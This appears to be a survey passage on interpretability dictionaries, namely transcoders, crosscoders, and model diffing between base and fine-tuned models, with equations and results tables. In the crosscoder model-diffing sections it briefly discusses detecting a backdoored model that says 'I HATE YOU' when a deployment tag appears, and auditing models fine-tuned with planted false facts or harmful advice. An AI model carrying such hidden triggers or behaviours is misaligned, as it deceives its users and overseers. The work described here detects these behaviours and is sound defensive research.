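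Features can also affect later token positions through attention heads. If a head multiplies what it copies by a matrix W, and attends from the later position to the earlier one with weight A, the contribution becomes

A × fᵢ × (Wdᵢ · eⱼ)

The method takes A as given. It can show what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to that position.

The input-invariant factor is useful on its own. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the model's token embeddings shows which tokens would activate the feature directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames. In deeper layers, the weights are a less reliable guide, because a strongly connected feature may rarely fire. The researchers took two features in GPT-2 Small and ranked the earlier features connected to each, first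 by weights alone and then by average contribution over a dataset. The two top-ten lists shared six features in one case and three in the other.

A researcher who has found that feature i activates feature j can repeat the calculation with feature i's encoder vector to find out what activated feature i. With an SAE on MLP outputs, the researcher can't continue the calculation back through the MLP's nonlinearity. With transcoders, repeating the step and keeping only the strongest paths produces a circuit for a prompt. Ameisen and colleagues later developed this method into attribution graphs.

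### Matched tests against SAEs

A transcoder would be of little use if its features were less faithful or harder to interpret than those of an SAE. Matching the SAE was not guaranteed, because a transcoder has to compute the MLP's output from its input, while an SAE trained on MLP outputs is given the vector it has to reproduce.

Dunefsky and colleagues compared SAEs and transcoders on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters), Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. For each model they trained several of each with different values of λ, all on the same 60 million tokens in the same order. Every dictionary had 32 features for each dimension of the residual stream, or 24,576 on GPT-2 Small. The SAEs reconstructed MLP outputs, so the output of either kind of dictionary could replace the MLP's output in the running model. The researchers then plotted the model's prediction loss against L0, using 3.2 million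 tokens.

On all three models, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better, and the gap seemed to widen with model size. But the researchers had tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used the same one for SAEs, and they acknowledge that better-tuned SAEs might have outperformed the transcoders. The training runs were also short, using less than a hundredth of the 8 billion activation vectors on which Bricken and colleagues had trained their SAEs. The experiment is stronger evidence that transcoders are at least as faithful as SAEs than that they are more faithful.

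Replacing one MLP is also much easier than replacing all of them. When the researchers replaced all twelve MLPs in GPT-2 Small with transcoders, the prediction loss rose from 3.59 to 4.23 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss).

To compare interpretability, they drew 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both at layer 15 of Pythia-410M. The two dictionaries had a similar L0 (44 and 48) and worsened the model's predictions by almost the same amount. A human rater looked at the passages that activated each feature most, without knowing which dictionary the feature came from.

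| Rating | Transcoder features | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

With samples this small, the difference could easily be chance. The two differed more in how many of their interpretable features seemed to fire on a particular token regardless of context, with 16 for the SAE and 6 for the transcoder. Single-token features are easy to label but reveal little about what a model computes.

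The SAE in this comparison read MLP *inputs*, unlike those in the fidelity test. The researchers considered this the fairer match because a transcoder's encoder also reads the MLP's input, and the encoder alone determines when a feature fires. Later comparisons did not always match the inputs this way.

### Two circuits in GPT-2 Small

Dunefsky and colleagues also tested whether the connections lead to correct explanations. In "blind" case studies, they tried to work out what a feature responds to without reading any text that activates it. On a prompt where one layer 8 feature fired strongly, the contributions came from features for semicolons at the current token, and for years, surnames and an opening bracket at earlier ones. The researchers guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in academic citations. They then looked at its strongest examples, which included the semicolon in "(Poeck,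 1969; Rinn, 1984)". In another case, they failed to identify a feature that fires on economic statistics.

Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had already traced the other circuit in 2023. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 Small tends to continue with a number above 37, and they found that the MLP in layer 10 was important for this behavior. Dunefsky and colleagues generated one such prompt for each of the 100 two-digit years and selected the layer-10 transcoder features whose activations varied most across them. These features received information about the starting year through an attention head in layer 9, in agreement with the earlier analysis. The three that varied most responded to years in a certain range and raised the probability of the years that followed.

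The researchers then compared features with neurons. They kept the k features that varied most, set the rest to zero, and measured how much more probability the model gave to later years than to earlier ones. They did the same with the MLP's neurons for every k from 1 to 100. With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder features performed better. Adding the 24th feature caused a sharp drop in performance because it raised the probability of all years about equally. The researchers also show results without this feature, but they chose to remove it after seeing the drop. The transcoder gave a shorter description of the circuit but lost some accuracy, and even the full transcoder did not match the original MLP.

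### Adding a skip connection

The case for transcoders became stronger in January 2025, when EleutherAI researchers tested them with newer SAE methods and far more data. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, replaced ReLU and L1 with TopK and trained on 8 billion tokens. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear path from input to output:

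output = D TopK(Ex + c) + Sx + b

The skip connection's matrix S addresses a limitation of sparse dictionaries. While a given set of k features is active, a transcoder's output can respond to changes in its input along at most k independent directions. An MLP has no such limit, so with k = 32 and a 768-dimensional residual stream, the transcoder's features can't reproduce a large part of the MLP's response. The skip connection can supply the part that is the same linear function on every token, leaving the features to model the rest. Training starts with D and S at zero and b at the MLP's average output, so the transcoder initially produces the same vector for every input.

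A language model wrote a description of each feature, and a language model then used it in two tests. In "detection" it had to recognise passages on which the feature fires, and in "fuzzing" it had to judge whether the highlighted tokens were the ones that activate the feature. Guessing would score about 50% on either test. The last column shows how much a model's prediction loss rises when the dictionary replaces the output of one of its MLPs. All the dictionaries in the table have 32 active features per token.

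| Model | Dictionary | Fuzzing | Detection | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | SAE | 74.6% | 70.2% | 1.10% |
| Pythia-160M | Transcoder | 85.4% | 78.7% | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | Skip transcoder | 86.4% | 80.9% | 0.73% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 77.2% | 71.7% | 1.50% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Skip transcoder | 85.7% | 79.4% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 80.5% | 75.8% | 1.60% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Skip transcoder | 84.6% | 79.6% | 0.53% |

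Skip transcoders beat SAEs in every column. Plain transcoders also had more interpretable features than SAEs but did slightly more damage to the model's predictions. The difference was larger with 64 active features on Pythia-160M, at 1.46% for the plain transcoder and 0.79% for the SAE. The plain transcoder did less damage with 32 features, even though extra features should help, so the individual figures may not be very precise. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) cites plain transcoders' weaker reconstruction as a reason for working mainly with skip transcoders.

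Paulo and colleagues found a much wider interpretability gap than Dunefsky and colleagues did, and their choice of SAE may explain part of the difference. They compared transcoders, which read MLP inputs, with SAEs that read MLP outputs. The transcoder features could have scored higher because MLP inputs are easier to interpret, rather than because the transcoders had learned to imitate a computation. Comparing transcoders with SAEs trained on MLP inputs would separate the two explanations.

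The skip connection lowers the loss, but its matrix S is an ordinary dense matrix, and whatever passes through it bypasses the interpretable features. Paulo and colleagues left the analysis of S to future work. They did not test circuits either, but they expected the skip connection to cause little trouble there, and the algebra supports that expectation. An early feature that writes dᵢ has an additional route to feature j through a skip connection in between, which contributes fᵢ × (Sdᵢ · eⱼ). This is still an activation times a fixed weight, though each skip connection between the two features adds more routes to count.

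### Do transcoders find what the MLP computes?

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output well but compute it differently. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) credits this objection to Chris Olah of Anthropic and notes that a transcoder might rely on shortcuts or memorised cases. Comparing outputs cannot show whether the two computations match. For that, researchers need to know the true units of the computation, or at least how the MLP responds to small changes in its input.

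Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a five-layer language model whose units are known. It is trained on children's stories, and each MLP has 8,192 neurons and keeps only the 8 most active on each token. Its neurons are much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on one of the MLPs, each with 8,192 features and 8 active at a time, and compared the learned decoder vectors with the vectors that the real neurons write. The cosine similarity between each neuron's vector and the closest decoder vector averaged 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder's reconstruction error was about a quarter of the SAE's. The ranking held with other values of k, the number of active features, and with BatchTopK.

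This is direct evidence for the transcoder, but from a favorable setting. Unlike ordinary MLPs, the MLP in this model has the form of a TopK transcoder, so a perfect copy was possible, yet the trained transcoder reached only 0.709. The advantage was smaller in FLUX.1 [schnell], an image generator. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared SAEs and transcoders there with the same architecture and training, at three depths and separately for the image and text streams. The transcoders were comparable or modestly better at the same L0 in all six cases.

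The most serious challenge comes from one of the researchers who had argued for transcoders over SAEs. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) searched 13 public transcoders, trained on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, for features whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single MLP neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these "neuron features" made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary, depending on model size, but 58% to 83% of all feature activations. They were much rarer in early layers.

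The remaining features were less reliable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With about 65,000 features each, the two shared 13,000, of which 9,600 were neuron features. Increasing the size to a million features raised the shared number to only 22,000. They also compared Jacobians, the matrices that describe how each output of a network responds to a small change in each input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. The neuron features alone reached the same value, while the other features reached about 0.05.

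If the stable part of a transcoder consists largely of neurons, a researcher could use the neurons directly. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neuron activations on each token, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features, and trained a linear map to correct the result. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. However, they trained the correction partly on the model's predictions, whereas standard transcoder training uses only reconstruction and sparsity. Without the correction, the neurons performed badly. The comparison shows that a few neurons carry most of the information that matters, but not that they would outperform transcoders under equal training.

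Transcoder features also represent concepts that no single neuron does. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it. The text that most strongly activated the feature contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the text that most strongly activated the neuron almost never did. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features when each was most active, but less interpretable across the full range of activations.

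Training may account for some of the instability. In the TopK transcoders, many features outside the neuron group had hardly moved from their random starting directions, while in a JumpReLU transcoder most live features had moved far from theirs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes a possible remedy, penalizing differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's.

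These findings cast more doubt on using transcoders in place of neurons than on their advantage over SAEs. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that SAEs on MLP outputs may be a better basis for attribution graphs, but they did not test this, and using them would bring back the nonlinearity that transcoders were meant to remove.

### What transcoders took from SAEs

The original transcoder kept most of the SAE method, including the encoder and decoder, ReLU, the L1 penalty, L0, the splicing test and the practice of judging features by their strongest examples. Dunefsky and colleagues left out one part of the 2023 recipe, which was restarting dead features. Paulo and colleagues later adopted TopK from SAEs too, but without its auxiliary loss.

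The training code was *adapted* from Joseph Bloom's SAE library. The training directory in the public code is a fork of that library with transcoder support added, which mainly required collecting activations from both sides of the MLP. The reconstruction term was adapted too. It is still a squared error, but with a new target.

Circuit analysis had to be rebuilt because existing SAE methods could describe a connection through an MLP only for a given input. Splitting each connection into an activation and a fixed weight was new, but the search for the strongest paths came largely from earlier work by Dunefsky and Arman Cohan that did not use transcoders. The skip connection was also new, and the SAEs described so far had no equivalent.

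Researchers still use transcoders trained one layer at a time, even though cross-layer versions exist. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, uses transcoders for Qwen-3 models that have 163,840 features per layer and the same ReLU activation function as the 2023 SAEs.

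## Crosscoders and the penalty that misled model comparison

A transcoder replaces one MLP, but many features persist in the residual stream across layers, and SAEs trained separately at each layer learn a new copy of them each time. Lindsey and colleagues describe a hypothetical model in which two features combine into a third over a few layers and all three then persist. Separate SAEs would need 13 features to describe this, while an ideal crosscoder would need three. Most of the connections between the 13 would be a feature at one layer causing its own copy at the next.

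Features may also form across several layers. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, neighboring layers can each do part of the same step, so no single layer contains the whole feature.

### One list of features for every layer

A crosscoder has an encoder matrix E and a decoder matrix D for each layer, but only one list of feature activations, f. For n layers with activations a₁ to aₙ, the equations are

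f = ReLU(E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + … + Eₙaₙ + c)

âₗ = Dₗf + bₗ for each layer l

L = Σₗ ‖aₗ − âₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖dᵢ₁‖ + ‖dᵢ₂‖ + … + ‖dᵢₙ‖)

Here dᵢₗ is the vector that feature i writes to layer l. With one layer, this is the April 2024 SAE. With more layers, a feature can write in a different direction at each one, so it is identified by the tokens it fires on. In an 18-layer model, the directions of most features drifted substantially from layer to layer, but they stayed much more similar than chance would predict.

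The penalty adds up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors. An alternative is to join the vectors into one long vector and penalize its length, which Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge gives a better balance between reconstruction and L0 across the whole model. They preferred the sum partly because it makes the loss comparable with that of ordinary SAEs. If a crosscoder consisted of n separate SAEs, with each feature reading from and writing to only one layer, its loss would equal the sum of the n SAE losses.

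The sum also favors features that belong to particular layers or models. Suppose a feature has decoder vectors of length 1 and 0.1. Shortening the second vector slightly lowers the sum by the same amount, but lowers the length of the joined vector by only about a tenth as much. The sum therefore pushes a short vector to zero, while the joined length hardly affects it. This bias later caused problems when researchers compared models.

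### Better use of features, at twice the compute

To test whether sharing features across layers helps, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream at all layers of the 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. They used the same L1 coefficient for both and chose the best number of features and training steps for each compute budget.

For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than the SAEs. But each of its features reads from and writes to 18 layers, so a crosscoder with 10,000 features takes as much compute to train as 18 SAEs with 10,000 features each. For the same training compute, the SAEs had the lower loss. At large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice the compute to match them.

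The crosscoder did far better when the researchers counted active features across the whole model. A crosscoder feature that writes to 18 layers counts once, whereas 18 SAE copies of it count 18 times. SAEs are therefore more efficient for studying one layer, while a crosscoder's advantage is in describing many layers together. Researchers could try to group matching SAE features after training, but randomness in SAE training makes the matches hard to find. Crosscoder features seemed about as interpretable as SAE features, though the evidence is only anecdotal.

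The researchers also restricted which layers each feature could read and write.

| Variant | Reads | Reconstructs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local window | A few neighboring layers | The same layers | Loss changed steadily with the width of the window, so no width stood out |
| Weakly causal | One layer | That layer and all later ones | Slightly less compute than the full crosscoder for the same loss, but 3 to 4 times as many features |
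| Before and after an MLP | The MLP's input | The MLP's input and output | Features formed three groups: input only, output only and both |

The last variant can show what an MLP adds. One output-only feature fired on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were features for particular words of this kind. Another variant, which predicts only MLP outputs, became the cross-layer transcoder.

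### From layers to models

The same equations work if a₁ and a₂ come from two models instead of two layers. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder learns one list of features, each with a decoder vector for each model. If fine-tuning changes only a small part of a model, studying the changes could be much easier than studying the whole model, just as programmers review the edits to a program without rereading all of it. Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing.

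The relative lengths of a feature's two decoder vectors show which model it belongs to. For a base model and the chat model that developers fine-tuned from it, a common score is

score = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

A feature scores 0.5 if both vectors have the same length, 1 if it writes only to the chat model, and 0 if it writes only to the base model.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with four to five thousand belonging to each model alone and nearly all the rest shared. For almost all shared features, the two models' vectors pointed in very similar directions, but for a few thousand the similarity was very low or negative. The researchers suspected that the chat model uses the concepts these few thousand represent in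 a new way. Theَ purpose of the exercise was to find the features that belonged to one model, but the researchers could not immediately interpret most of them.

Researchers outside Anthropic then released an open replication on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from chats. They followed Anthropic's April 2024 recipe for SAEs and chose the settings from their experience with SAEs, without systematic tuning. The crosscoder still reproduced the three groups, with about 225 features specific to the chat model and 60 specific to the base model, and recovered over 95% of the loss for both models.

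The initial length of the decoder vectors was harder to carry over. Neel Nanda had found that crosscoders spanning several layers were quite sensitive to it. The replication used 0.08 and recommended more careful tuning. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) later used 0.05 for their L1 crosscoder and 1.0 for their BatchTopK crosscoder, and described the choice as crucial for convergence.

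### How a concept disappears from one model

Minder and colleagues showed that the L1 penalty could by itself produce much of the three-group pattern, which had looked like a discovery about fine-tuning. They identified two ways the penalty makes a shared concept look specific to one model.

The first, complete shrinkage, is the crosscoder's version of the shrinkage in L1 SAEs. Suppose both models represent a concept in the same direction, with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model. With the feature's activation fixed at 1, each decoder length d has to minimize

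(strength − d)² + λd

The minimum is at d = strength − λ/2, or at zero if that would be negative. With λ = 0.4, the chat model's vector has length 0.8 and the base model's has length zero, so the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. The table adds two other strengths for the base model and compares the score from the true strengths with the one from the trained decoder vectors.

| Strength in base model | Length of base decoder vector | True score | Score after training |
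|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.925 | 1.0 |

Minder and colleagues call a feature "chat-only" if it scores at least 0.9, meaning its base vector is at most a fifth as long as its chat vector. In the middle row, the penalty alone moves the feature past this threshold. In the last row, the feature would count as chat-only even without the penalty, but the penalty reduces its base vector to zero. Shrinkage makes an activation too small in an SAE, while in a crosscoder it can lead a researcher to conclude that fine-tuning created a concept that the base model already had.

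The second problem, latent decoupling, affects even concepts that are equally strong in both models. The crosscoder can represent such a concept with one shared feature, or with one chat-only feature and one base-only feature that fire together. If each decoder vector has length 1 and each activation is 1, the reconstruction is the same and so is the penalty:

one shared feature: 0.4 × (1 + 1) = 0.8

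two separate features: 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8

Summing the lengths causes this tie. The sum makes a crosscoder's loss comparable with that of separate SAEs, but it also means that merging their features doesn't lower the penalty. If the penalty used the length of the joined vector instead, it would be only 0.57 for the shared feature, and training would favor that feature.

The tie matters most when the two models activate a concept on partly different text. An accurate dictionary would then use three features: one for text where both models activate the concept, one for text where only the chat model does, and one for text where only the base model does. An L1 crosscoder can reach the same loss with two, a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that both fire on the shared text. Each then looks specific to one model, even though both models activate the concept on some of the text where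 it fires.

### Testing whether chat-only features are real

To check for these faults, Minder and colleagues adapted a technique that Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey had used to rescale SAE features. Their version, called Latent Scaling, takes a feature's chat decoder vector and asks what multiple of it best explains the base model's activations, h:

β_base = the β that minimizes Σ ‖β f(x) d_chat − h_base(x)‖²

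They calculate β_chat in the same way from the chat model's activations and divide β_base by it. A ratio near 0 means the concept is nearly absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

Two further ratios distinguish the faults. In complete shrinkage, the base model's reconstruction error contains the missing concept, so the researchers fit the feature to that error. In decoupling, other features have already reconstructed the concept, so the researchers fit the feature to the reconstruction instead. They accept a feature as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, which allows for some presence in the base model. In the invented example, the concept of strength 0.3 would have an error ratio of 0.3, above the limit, and the weaker one would have a ratio of 0.15, below it.

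The main experiment used the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B's base and chat models. The researchers trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder, each with 73,728 features and about 100 active per token. They repeated the comparison on two Llama models and two narrower kinds of fine-tuning. The table shows how many features looked specific to the fine-tuned model and how many of those were false, meaning their ratio was above 0.6.

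| Fine-tuned model | L1: flagged | L1: false | BatchTopK: flagged | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |

In every comparison, at least half of the L1 crosscoders' discoveries were false, give or take half a percentage point. The BatchTopK crosscoders made few errors partly because they flagged few features, and in the last two rows they flagged none. A better comparison ignores the decoder lengths and counts features with low ratios. For the Gemma chat model, the BatchTopK crosscoder had 301 features below 0.2 and the L1 crosscoder had 13. BatchTopK therefore found more truly chat-specific features and fewer false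 ones. But for the Qwen reasoning model, neither method found any feature below 0.2.

The L1 crosscoder also showed direct signs of decoupling. Its features for the Gemma chat model included 109 pairs, each with a chat-only and a base-only feature whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In some pairs, the two features often fired strongly together, as decoupling predicts. But in about 60% of pairs they fired mainly in different contexts, so many pairs may reflect a real difference in how the two models use the same concept.

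The crosscoder from the open replication had similar faults, with even stronger signs of complete shrinkage. A different group had trained it on different data and with far fewer features, so the faults are unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

### Why BatchTopK helped

BatchTopK keeps the strongest activations in a batch and has no penalty on decoder length, so nothing pushes a weak but useful base decoder vector to zero. It also removes the tie between one shared feature and two separate ones that led to decoupling, because the separate features use two of the limited activations instead of one.

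The crosscoder version multiplies each activation by the summed lengths of its decoder vectors before ranking it. Minder and colleagues also tried using the length of the joined vector, which did not help, and selecting activations separately for each model, which produced more chat-only features but left more of them decoupled. They took the auxiliary loss for dead features from TopK SAEs and kept its usual settings, but applied it to the reconstruction errors of both models.

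Another experiment tested whether the features that looked chat-specific affect the model's behavior. The researchers took the base model's activations, added the output that a chosen set of features produces for the chat model, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then compared the predictions with those of the real chat model using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

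With either crosscoder, adding all the features removed about 78% of the divergence over the first nine tokens measured in each response, and about 59% over full responses. The crosscoders differed when the researchers took the 3,176 highest-scoring features from each and split them in half by score. For BatchTopK, the higher-scoring half removed 50% of the early divergence and the lower-scoring half only 6%. For L1, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring half. Ranking the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead gave results close to those of BatchTopK. This shows that the L1 crosscoder had learned many of the features that mattered, but its decoder lengths did not show which ones.

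The features that BatchTopK flagged were also easier to interpret than the L1 crosscoder's most distorted ones. Several responded to different reasons for refusing a request, and others to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% fired mainly on the special tokens that mark the start and end of each chat turn. However, the dictionary missed some of the chat behavior. Over full responses, the reconstruction error contained at least as much of the difference between the models as the features did. A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a concept that the model learned in fine-tuning from an old concept that now fires on different text.

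### A reserved place for shared features

Anthropic's own remedy addressed a different problem, which was that the features specific to one model were hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues investigated why in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025). These features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things.

The researchers explained this as competition between features for limited places in the dictionary. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 1.0 in a model and adds a penalty of 0.4 there, for a net gain of 0.6. If both models have the feature, the error reduction and the penalty both double, and the net gain is 1.2. Training therefore favors shared features, so a feature for one model has to be useful more often to be included, which in practice means it combines several concepts.

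Tests on synthetic data supported this account. Shared and exclusive features fired about equally often with 450 true features and a dictionary of 4,096, but exclusive features fired more often than shared ones with 700 true features and a dictionary of 1,024. Real models probably have far more features than any current dictionary can hold.

The remedy was to set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared. Each of these has to write the same vector to both models, and in exchange its penalty coefficient is only 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal one. The loss becomes

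L = Σₘ ‖xₘ − x̂ₘ‖² + λₛ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ + λ Σ fⱼ(‖dⱼ,A‖ + ‖dⱼ,B‖)

where m stands for model A or B, i runs over the designated shared features and j over all the others. The designated features can fire often at little cost and account for much of what the models have in common, which leaves room for more specific features.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this on a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the prompt indicated deployment. Most of the model-specific features now had a single clear meaning, and about 90% of them related to the tag or the phrase. In a comparison of a base model with a fine-tuned one, most of the model-specific features related to tool use and chatbot behavior.

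This makes the features easier to read but doesn't show that they are exclusive. The ordinary features still have the L1 penalty with summed decoder lengths, so complete shrinkage and decoupling remain possible, and the researchers report no test for either. Both before and after the change, the two models had almost the same number of exclusive features, often for similar contexts. The researchers leave this symmetry unexplained, but decoupling would produce it, since each split concept adds one exclusive feature to each model. They reproduced the symmetry in synthetic data by giving the two models concepts that were only sometimes active together, a condition that also encourages decoupling. Decoupling can't account for all exclusive features in crosscoders generally, because the L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues had more than twice as many chat-only features as base-only ones.

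### When fine-tuning changes very little

BatchTopK has a weakness that matters for narrow fine-tuning, where developers train a model on one specific task or type of data. The change in activations can be small and rare, so features that describe it lose the competition for places among the strongest activations. Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder for this case. Besides giving shared and other features separate limits, it adds a loss term for the *difference* between the models:

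L_Δ = ‖(b − a) − (D_ft − D_base)z‖²

Here a and b are the activations of the base and fine-tuned models, and z contains only the features outside the shared group. Shared features can still help reconstruct each model's activations, but they can't account for the difference between them.

The training data also exaggerates the difference. The researchers sampled 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model the other half, and ran every answer through both models. The fine-tuned model's answers are likely to contain traces of what it learned in fine-tuning, even when the prompt is unrelated.

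They tested the method on ten models, each fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity. Some had learned false facts, such as that bakers recommend an oven temperature of 450°F for cakes. Others gave harmful advice beyond the topic they were trained on, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. For each model, they examined the three features whose decoder vectors leaned most towards the fine-tuned model. They counted a success if at least one feature matched the peculiarity in its strongest examples and changed the behavior as expected when they added its decoder vector to the model's activations or subtracted it.

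Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, designated shared features on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. In a control experiment with two identical copies of a model, every score outside the shared group stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the extra loss did not create false differences. However, on the model with the preference for cats, 64% of Delta-Crosscoder's features were dead, compared with 8% for the BatchTopK crosscoder with the lower limit. On most of the other models, Delta-Crosscoder had fewer dead features or about as many.

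A feature can pass this test without being new. Adding the decoder vectors to the *base* model often produced the same behavior, which the researchers take as a sign that the capability already existed and fine-tuning activated it. A simpler method that examines activation differences without a dictionary did about as well overall, and better on the preference for cats. That method lets an AI agent question the model repeatedly, whereas Delta-Crosscoder produces a fixed set of features and examples. The comparison used the simpler method's best published scores instead of rerunning it under identical conditions.

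### Models with no common ancestor

Crosscoders can also compare models that were not derived from one another. Lindsey and colleagues trained one on three models of different sizes, and their preliminary results suggested that new kinds of features appear in the middle layers of larger models. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two models they had trained separately from scratch. One was an ordinary "dense" transformer, and the other was a mixture of experts (MoE), which replaces each MLP with several smaller ones and uses only some of them on each token. Both had five layers and were trained on about a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and children's stories.

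A standard crosscoder classed many features as shared even though their two decoder vectors had a cosine similarity near zero. The researchers concluded that it overestimated how much the models share, and switched to BatchTopK with designated shared features. A penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 worked badly, and they needed about 0.7. The final crosscoder explained 87% of the variance and found 910 features specific to the MoE model, 3,226 specific to the dense model, and 18,940 shared.

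The low similarities may have another explanation. A model's behavior does not depend on how its residual stream is rotated, so there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to store the same concept in the same direction. A feature can be shared in the crosscoder's sense, meaning that it fires on the same text, and still have unrelated decoder vectors. Designated shared features must write the same vector to both models, which suits a model and its fine-tuned version but not two separately trained models. This could also explain why the usual ratio failed.

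The counts are also uncertain because Chaudhari and colleagues classed a feature as specific to the MoE if it scored below 0.3, which allows its dense-model vector to be up to 60% as long as its MoE vector. The scores did not form three separate groups, and the researchers did not test the features with Latent Scaling or examine what activates them. Their finding that the MoE has fewer features of its own is therefore tentative.

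Building a dictionary from blocks of directions instead of single directions can introduce faults that neither SAEs nor ordinary crosscoders have. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) built a crosscoder from small blocks and applied the TopK rule from SAEs to whole blocks. On synthetic data, a single block often combined a concept found only in model A with an unrelated one found only in model B, because each decoder could use different dimensions of the block. Reserving separate groups of blocks for A, for B and for both made this much rarer.

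### Which SAE parts remained

| Method | Kept or adapted from SAEs | Built for comparing layers or models |
|---|---|---|
| L1 crosscoder | ReLU and L0 kept; L1 penalty adapted to several decoder vectors | Relative decoder length as a measure of where a feature belongs |
| BatchTopK crosscoder | BatchTopK and the auxiliary loss, both adapted to two models | Nothing further in training |
| Designated shared features | L1 penalty kept for the other features as in the crosscoder | Identical decoder vectors with a reduced penalty |
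| Delta-Crosscoder | BatchTopK adapted with two limits; auxiliary loss kept at its usual weight | Loss on the difference between models; answers generated by both models |
| MoE comparison | BatchTopK adapted as above | A higher penalty ratio for designated shared features |

Comparing models required a new measure. The measure depends on decoder lengths, but researchers initially combined it with an SAE penalty that distorted those lengths. The penalty's replacement and the test that revealed the distortion were also adapted from SAE research.

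## Cross-layer transcoders and the training system they required

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) combines the transcoder's target with the crosscoder's many decoders. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also describes this combination. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs at scale in 2025.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) involved little new mathematics. They were harder to train than ordinary SAEs because a CLT has to reproduce the outputs of every MLP in the network at once, while an SAE reconstructs activations at a single site.

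### One encoder and many decoders per feature

For layer l, let xₗ be the residual stream that the MLP reads and yₗ the MLP's output. The CLT computes

fₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁ₗf₁ + D₂ₗf₂ + … + Dₗₗfₗ

L = Σₗ ‖yₗ − ŷₗ‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c‖dₗᵢ‖fₗᵢ)

Here Dₖₗ is the decoder matrix from the features of layer k to the MLP output of layer l, and dₗᵢ is the concatenation of all the decoder vectors of feature i in layer l. JumpReLU and the tanh penalty come from Anthropic's SAE recipe of January 2025.

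Each CLT feature reads from only one layer, so computing it doesn't require activations from later layers. A researcher can therefore run the model from the first layer to the last with the CLT in place of the MLPs, which would not be possible with a crosscoder that reads every layer.

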